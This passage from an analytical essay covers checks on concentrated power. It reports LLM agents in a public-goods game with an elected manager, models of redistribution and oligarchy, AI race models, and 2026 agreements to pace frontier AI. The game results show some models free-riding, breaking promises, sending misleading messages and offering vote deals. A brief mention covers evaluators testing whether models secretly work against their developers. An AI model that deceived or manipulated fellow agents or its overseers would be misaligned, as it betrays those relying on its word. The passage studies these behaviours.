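Other researchers have worked on detecting such behaviour, and better detection would raise *q* in the sanction condition. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) developed tools for identifying deception and betrayal in the game, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) points out that deception succeeds only if it goes undetected.

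But detection doesn't guarantee punishment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Diplodocus, a Meta system that played a version of Diplomacy without messages, where every attack is visible on the board. In one game, it moved into an Austrian home territory early on, which players would often treat as an act of war. It was still able to attack there again later, and it finished in an extremely strong position.

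### A manager who can impose fines

Groups can also give an agent, called an *enforcer*, special authority to punish or reward others. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with language models in the Hierarchical Game. Five agents, each instructed to maximise its own earnings, play for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among all five.

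In most versions, one agent is the manager. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens per round on fines and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine takes three from the agent being fined, and each token spent on a reward gives three to the agent being rewarded. Every five rounds, the agents elect a manager. The current manager defends its record, all the candidates make speeches, and candidates can send private offers to voters. The candidate with the most votes wins.

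The fines are large enough to deter free-riding. A worker who keeps 20 tokens loses 6.4 from the pool, for a net gain of 13.6. The manager can cancel this gain by spending 5 tokens on a fine of 15. With a budget of 10 tokens, it can deter two free-riders at once but not three. The manager bears the cost of the fines but can still benefit from punishing. If a fine leads one worker to contribute everything in the next round, the manager gets back 6.4 tokens for the 5 it spent.

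Grok 3 is the paper's main example of successful enforcement. It cooperated in 16% of its choices without a manager and in all of them with one, but the agents could send messages only in the second case. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices when all five agents were copies of the same model and had no manager. Seyedin and colleagues ran the version without messages in two batches.

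| Model | No messages, first batch | No messages, second batch | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 55.5 | 93 |
| Grok 3 | 16 | 4.5 | 95 |
| Qwen Plus | 0 | 0 | 62 |

Messages alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95%, so the manager can account for only the last few percentage points. Qwen cooperated in 56% to 76% of its choices under a manager, little different from its 62% with messages alone, and it kept making promises and breaking them.

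The first two columns should match because the rules were the same, but Gemini's figures differ by about 40 percentage points. Seyedin and colleagues ran each version two to five times and gave no margins of error, so even fairly large differences could be due to chance. They also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude scored 100% without messages while contributing an average of only 10 tokens out of 20.

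In all six pairings where one model managed four workers of a different model, the managers spent nothing on fines or rewards, yet at least 91% of choices were cooperative. If the power to punish had any effect in these groups, it was only as a threat.

### One free-rider and two

Groups of five different models cooperated in 99% to 100% of their choices when they had an elected manager. Seyedin and colleagues then removed the manager to see whether the other agents could stop Grok and Qwen, which had free-ridden most, from free-riding again.

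| Group without a manager | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| Four Claude agents and Qwen | 99.5% |
| All models except Qwen | 99.5% |
| All models except Gemini | 90% |
| All models except DeepSeek | 86.5% |
| All models except Grok | 85.5% |
| All models except GPT-4o | 84% |
| All models except Claude | 80.5% |

Four Claude agents kept Qwen contributing nearly everything it had for all 20 rounds, and Grok also kept contributing in the group without Qwen. In every group that included both Qwen and Grok, the two agents' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the other agents can keep one free-rider contributing, but not two.

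The payoffs may explain this. If one agent keeps its tokens and the other four contribute everything, the four get 25.6 each, more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. With two free-riders, the three contributors get only 19.2 each and would be better off if they all stopped contributing. This can happen without punishment, although the study doesn't establish that the agents reasoned this way.

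However, the group without Grok doesn't fit the conclusion. Qwen was its only habitual free-rider, yet cooperation still fell to 85.5%. If the other four agents contributed in every round, Qwen contributed in only about 28%. Who the other agents are may matter as much as the number of free-riders. Four copies of Claude may set a clearer example than four different models, but two runs of each group are too few to tell.

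### Pay, secrecy and elections

In another version, the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, or 25 between elections. The next table shows how often agents privately offered deals, such as favours in return for votes, with and without the salary. The last two columns give the percentage of messages in which an agent's stated plan differed substantially from what it contributed, first when everyone could see the manager's fines, then when agents saw only their own losses, without explanation.

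| Model | Offers per 100 choices, no salary | Offers per 100 choices, salary | Misleading messages, public fines | Misleading messages, anonymous fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 | 0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.4% |

When the manager earned a salary, three models that hadn't tried making deals before started to do so. When the manager instead lost 3 tokens per round, the agents made fewer offers. This resembles the election experiment in Singapore, where a position was worth buying votes for because it produced eggs.

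However, the two sides honoured only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. Some offers may also have been harmless, because a candidate who promises to reward cooperative workers is trying to win votes but is also describing what a good manager would do.

Anonymous fines made misleading messages more common in four of the six models, but only by two to four percentage points. The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because the paper's appendix lists only four models for this experiment. The manager still saw every contribution and could fine as heavily as before, so anonymity didn't change the sanction. Agents that can't see others paying fines may underestimate the risk of being fined.

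Elections rarely replaced the manager. Single-model groups held 27 elections and never did so. Mixed groups did so in 4 of 48 elections (8.3%), and in all four cases the job passed between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues consider diversity necessary for turnover, but these results are much stronger evidence that managers are hard to remove than that diversity makes turnover more likely. If turnover were equally likely in both kinds of group, all four changes would still fall in the mixed groups about 16% of the time.

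### Why the managers stayed

The voting rule favoured the manager in office, because managers could vote for themselves and opposition votes were usually split among several candidates. In a group of five, a manager with its own vote and one other wins if the remaining three agents each choose someone different, even though those three wanted a change. A run-off between the two leading candidates would remove this advantage.

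Voters also couldn't check whether the manager had fined the right agents, because only the manager knew what each had contributed. Voters saw only the total contributions and, in the standard version, the fines and the manager's reasons for them. Many groups may have had no reason to replace the manager, because they were cooperating well. The study would be more informative about accountability if some groups had had a manager that took bribes or punished unfairly.

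Some of the rules limited what a manager could do, since its budget never grew and it paid for every fine itself. Publishing the fines seems to have helped keep most models honest, and removing the salary gave them less reason to trade favours for votes. These managers were far more constrained than the king in Borah's simulation, who could empty the shared pool while the peasants had no way to sanction him.

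Rotating the manager's job every round eliminated entrenchment and barely reduced agents' gains. Averaged over the six models, agents gained about 302 tokens each under a permanent manager, 299 under a rotating one and 295 under an elected one. In this game, the program handed over the job automatically. Without that, a manager that controlled the only means of punishment could refuse to leave, and the others would need enough combined strength to remove it.

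## Regulation: caps, redistribution and agreements between rivals

Fines punish particular acts, so they don't stop an agent from extending its lead while obeying every rule. A regulator might limit that growth directly by redistributing part of every agent's holdings after each round, or by restricting what winners can do with their gains. Rivals might also agree to slow down together.

### How much redistribution stops a lead from growing

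In an earlier example, two agents staked everything they had in each round and divided the total according to the contest success function. Suppose a regulator now pools a fraction τ of all resources after each contest and divides it equally between the agents. The example is only an illustration because neither agent can change how hard it fights.

If the leader's share is ½ + *d*, with *d* small, the contest multiplies the gap *d* by about *m*, the decisiveness. The regulator then multiplies it by 1 − τ. The lead shrinks only if *m*(1 − τ) is below 1, or

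$$\tau > 1-\frac{1}{m}.$$

The regulator therefore has to redistribute more than 20% of everything in each round at *m* = 1.25, and more than 50% at *m* = 2. At *m* = 2, the contest turns a 51:49 split into 52:48, and redistributing exactly half turns it back into 51:49. Redistributing any larger fraction eventually removes even a very large lead, because the contest multiplies large gaps by less than *m*.

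Smaller fractions still limit the leader. The table shows where its share settles at *m* = 2.

| Fraction redistributed each round | Leader's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 30% | 82% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 50% or more | 50% |

The first ten points of redistribution lowered the leader's share by about 5 points, and the last ten lowered it by 22. A government that tried a little redistribution and saw almost no effect could wrongly conclude that more wouldn't help.

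At *m* = 1, where the contest favours neither side, any amount of redistribution shrinks the lead. The yard-sale model, in which agents bet on fair coins, behaves similarly. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* shows that any positive wealth tax, shared out equally, stops one agent from ending up with everything. A simple income tax on agents' gains from exchange does not prevent this outcome.

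### When oligarchy appears

More redistribution is necessary if the coin favours the rich. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, gave the richer agent in each exchange an advantage proportional to the wealth gap. They called the strength of this advantage ζ and the rate of redistribution τ. An *oligarchy* appears, meaning that a vanishingly small part of the population holds a substantial part of the wealth, when ζ is larger than τ. The oligarch's long-run share is then

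$$1-\frac{\tau}{\zeta}.$$

If ζ is 4% per period, an oligarch ends up with three quarters of all wealth when τ is 1%, half when it is 2%, and a quarter when it is 3%. At 4%, there is no oligarch. As in the contest, redistribution has to outpace the leader's advantage.

*The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* adds the speed of the change. If *c* is the oligarch's share, it grows at the rate

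$$\frac{dc}{dt}=c\,[\zeta(1-c)-\tau].$$

The oligarch gains from the wealth that others still hold, 1 − *c*, and loses to redistribution. Suppose its share has reached 75% and the government raises τ from 1% to 3%. The share falls to 50% after about 29 periods and to 30% after about 139, on its way to 25%. Redistribution can therefore reverse dominance in this model, but the decline slows sharply as the share nears 25%. Because τ is the rate on the very wealthiest, a tax that everyone else pays and the oligarch avoids can't prevent oligarchy.

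The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. Most countries have a wealth Gini between 0.6 and 0.8, while most of the surviving hunter-gatherer societies that researchers have studied are at 0.25 or below. Boghosian and colleagues suggest that the threshold may separate the two groups. This is speculative, because they had no direct measurements of ζ or τ, and their model leaves out production and consumption. They say it needs many improvements before anyone uses it for policy. A later version of the model fits American wealth data remarkably well, according to *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling*, but a good fit to one distribution doesn't establish that the mechanism is right.

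How wealth concentrates also depends on who trades with whom. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) cites a proof that, in many networks, wealth ends up with several agents instead of one, and no two of them are neighbours. Each is then dominant locally, which a national or global measure of inequality could fail to show.

### Making a win count for less

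A regulator can also make the contest less decisive. Reducing *m* from 2 to 1.25 lowers the redistribution needed to stop a lead from growing from 50% to 20%. Competition law does something like this when it forces a dominant firm to license its patents or bans it from tying customers to its other products, since a given lead then wins fewer customers.

Separating functions stops an agent from using a win in one contest to win another. In the Singapore election experiment, an early lead grew only when players could spend their eggs on votes. The prize was the same in both conditions, which differed only in whether it could help a player win the next election.

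Caps are simpler, but their effect depends on what they limit. A cap that holds a leader's growth to its rivals' 10% a round keeps its relative lead constant. A cap on stakes only slows the concentration of wealth. In the yard-sale model, a poor agent that bets 10% of its wealth each round has about 37% of it left after a hundred wins and a hundred losses. Capping the bet at 1% would raise that to about 99%, but wealth would still drift towards the rich. A cap on total holdings stops a leader at a chosen level, provided that the leader can't split into two firms that act as one.

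AT&T, which ran the Bell System in the United States, owned most of the country's local telephone networks, the main long-distance service and the company that made AT&T's equipment. In 1956, it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free and to stay out of most other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that innovation building on those patents rose by 17%, mostly because of young and small companies. But it rose only outside telecommunications equipment. In that market, rivals could now use AT&T's inventions but still couldn't sell to AT&T, which bought from its own equipment company.

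A second settlement took effect in 1984 and separated the local networks from the long-distance business. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to less than 60% in roughly a decade, though new technology also helped its rivals, so the separation doesn't explain the whole decline. The separation didn't last. After Congress loosened the rules in 1996, the seven regional companies began to merge, and by 2006 one of them had bought three of the others and AT&T itself. To keep working, a rule that blocks compounding has to stay in force for as long as the advantages of size remain.

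### When sanctions help in an AI race

In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, nobody enforced safety. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a regulator should enforce it. In their model, developers race through several steps to a large final prize. Safe developers move at speed 1, and their precautions reduce their payoff. Unsafe ones move at a higher speed *s* but lose everything with probability *p*. More successful strategies spread because developers copy them.

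If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than profits along the way. Two safe developers then expect half a prize each. Two unsafe ones expect half a prize multiplied by 1 − *p*, but finish *s* times as fast. Developers are better off if all of them are safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, or

$$p > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids a disaster. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be either type, safety is the better choice only when

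$$\tfrac12 + 0 > s(1-p)\left(1+\tfrac12\right), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

At *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Better for the developers | What spreads without rules | Effect of making everyone safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful progress |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Leaves developers better off |
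| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Changes little |

In longer races, profits along the way matter more and safe strategies do better, although Han and colleagues found conditions in which society should encourage risk-taking.

The result in the first row depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. Suppose other people together lose nine times as much as the developer in a disaster. At *s* = 1.5, safety is then better whenever the chance of disaster is above about 3%, rather than 33%, and most of the range in which regulation "slows useful progress" disappears. Faster AI could also benefit outsiders, which would raise the threshold. The model is a useful warning against assuming that sanctions always help, but a government can't use it to conclude that a 20% risk of disaster is acceptable.

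Later work tried to avoid the harm in the first row. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing every unsafe developer reduces unsafe behaviour where it is harmful but also blocks beneficial innovation where the risk is low. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled developers who could choose whether to promise to be safe, and who were punished only if they broke that promise. This led to good outcomes in every kind of short race in the model. A plausible reason is that developers don't make the promise where everyone gains from speed, so there is nobody to punish.

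*Trust or Check?* (2026), whose model includes users who decide whether to monitor a developer's product, finds that unsafe developers can persist or even take over when enforcement is weak. Bad publicity can partly replace a regulator, but *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) finds that it fails if the reporting is unreliable, or if safety or access to the news costs too much. Most of these models assume that the winner takes everything, as *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, but advanced AI might support several successful developers.

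In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one, while raising the maximum risk of disaster had no clear effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in the same kind of race, in which an unsafe choice gives 1.5 steps of progress instead of 1 and the game lasts nine rounds on average. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. If AI developers behave like the human players, warning them about risk will achieve less than assuring them that their rivals are also being careful.

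### Agreements to slow down

AI developers began asking for that assurance in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement describes a Prisoner's Dilemma, since every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability.

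As with any sanction, the strength of such an agreement depends on who checks compliance and on what a company gains by breaking it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence scores poorly on both. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets up no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it isn't legally enforceable, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws.

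The companies agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor by 31 December, and they will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that ignored these dates would save some money and face no legal penalty. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company could keep every promise in it and still race as fast as it liked.

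To improve inspection, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Some banks have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

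One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of what Altman had promised. Evaluators make it more likely that someone notices a violation, but they can't impose a penalty, so a company that breaks its word risks only its reputation.

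### What a waiting period would do

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a law with risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of both AI-driven research and AI progress as a whole. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

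This directly limits compounding because, however fast the research becomes, each model can help build its successor only after the wait. The next table gives the largest number of AI-built generations that would fit into a year and the total waiting time over six generations.

| Waiting period | Most generations per year | Waiting time over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 12 weeks |
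| 60 days | 6 | About 12 months |
| 90 days | 4 | About 18 months |

At today's pace, a 14-day limit would hardly affect anyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers it hopelessly inadequate, even if AI needs six more generations to reach dangerous levels. The longer limits would matter much more if AI research sped up. They would also slow leaders more than followers if, as in Anthropic's version, they applied only to models that advance the frontier.

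A stricter rule is more tempting to break, though. A company that secretly skipped the wait would gain two weeks per generation under Anthropic's rule and up to three months under the proposed law. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not which model its researchers are using, so enforcing a long wait would depend heavily on evaluators who can see internal records.

A developer that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. A typical top model has led Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, so the delay is almost as long as a typical lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan. The accord doesn't limit releases, so Google broke no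 promise.

A foreign rival might gain less from limits on the leader than it seems to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates apply only while China is behind. A follower that caught up would have to make its own discoveries, but it would have no leader to restrain it.

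No agreement yet commits the two countries to slow down. They have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which each side can use to warn the other of an accident but not to check whether the other is keeping to a limit. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei, in his proposals, treats secret violations as a central difficulty of any agreement with an authoritarian government.

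### A regulator that becomes the strongest agent

All of these rules need somebody able to enforce them against the strongest agent. Suppose a hundred units of strength are spread among many agents, the leader has 30 of them, and the decisiveness is 2. A regulator that wants a 90% chance of defeating the leader needs 90 units, which would also give it a 45% chance of defeating all the agents combined. If it acted when the leader had only 15 units, it would need 45, and its chance against all the agents combined would be 17%. Early regulation is safer partly because a weaker regulator is enough.

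Carlsmith wants to keep power-maximisers from growing, but he finds the means of doing so frightening. People who argue for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, and may get a totalitarian or merely incompetent one. Even a well-meaning authority could behave like an old guild, shutting out newcomers and ending experiment and growth. It would also have to look far ahead and suppress conflicts within its own ranks, because competition could start again there. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He thinks the choice of whether to restrain competition depends on how bad it would be if left alone and on what an attempt to restrain it would produce.

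Rivals can also capture a regulator without defeating it. Freedom Bunker quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam expects the leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses this concern, but a company could still become subject to the rules just as it became a serious challenger.

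Pacing agreements also conflict with competition law, because firms that agree to hold back their products are doing what a cartel does, whatever their reasons. Amodei therefore wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. If the exemptions are too broad, a rule meant to slow a race could protect the companies already in front.

One old reply is to divide the regulator's power. James Madison argued in 1788 that a constitution should set officials' ambitions against each other. In the example above, three bodies with 30 units each could together defeat the leader 90% of the time. If one body tried to take over, it would face the other two and the agents' hundred units, and would win only about 3% of the time. But this works only if the bodies act together against the leader and separately otherwise. If they can't agree, a body acting alone has only an even chance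 against the leader. The leader could also win over the bodies one at a time.

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on people outside the government. They argue that liberty depends on a lasting contest between state and society. A state that is much stronger than society becomes despotic, while one that is much weaker can't protect people from each other. Between these extremes, state and society each have to keep growing stronger to match the other, rather like the close rivals in Papazyan's model. Athens, one of their examples, had a working government, and its citizens could vote once a year to exile someone for ten years, which let them remove anyone who seemed too powerful.

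On this view, a stronger regulator is safe only if courts, journalists and voters become stronger too. The argument rests on broad historical comparison, and it is easier to tell afterwards that a country has left the corridor than to measure how close it is to the edge. Rules that let evaluators publish their findings would help society keep up with both companies and regulators. But AI could also weaken society's ability to check the government. A government depends on inspectors, soldiers and clerks who can refuse orders, just as Beren's pharaoh depended on his generals. A regulator that replaced such workers with copies of an obedient AI system would need the consent of far fewer people.
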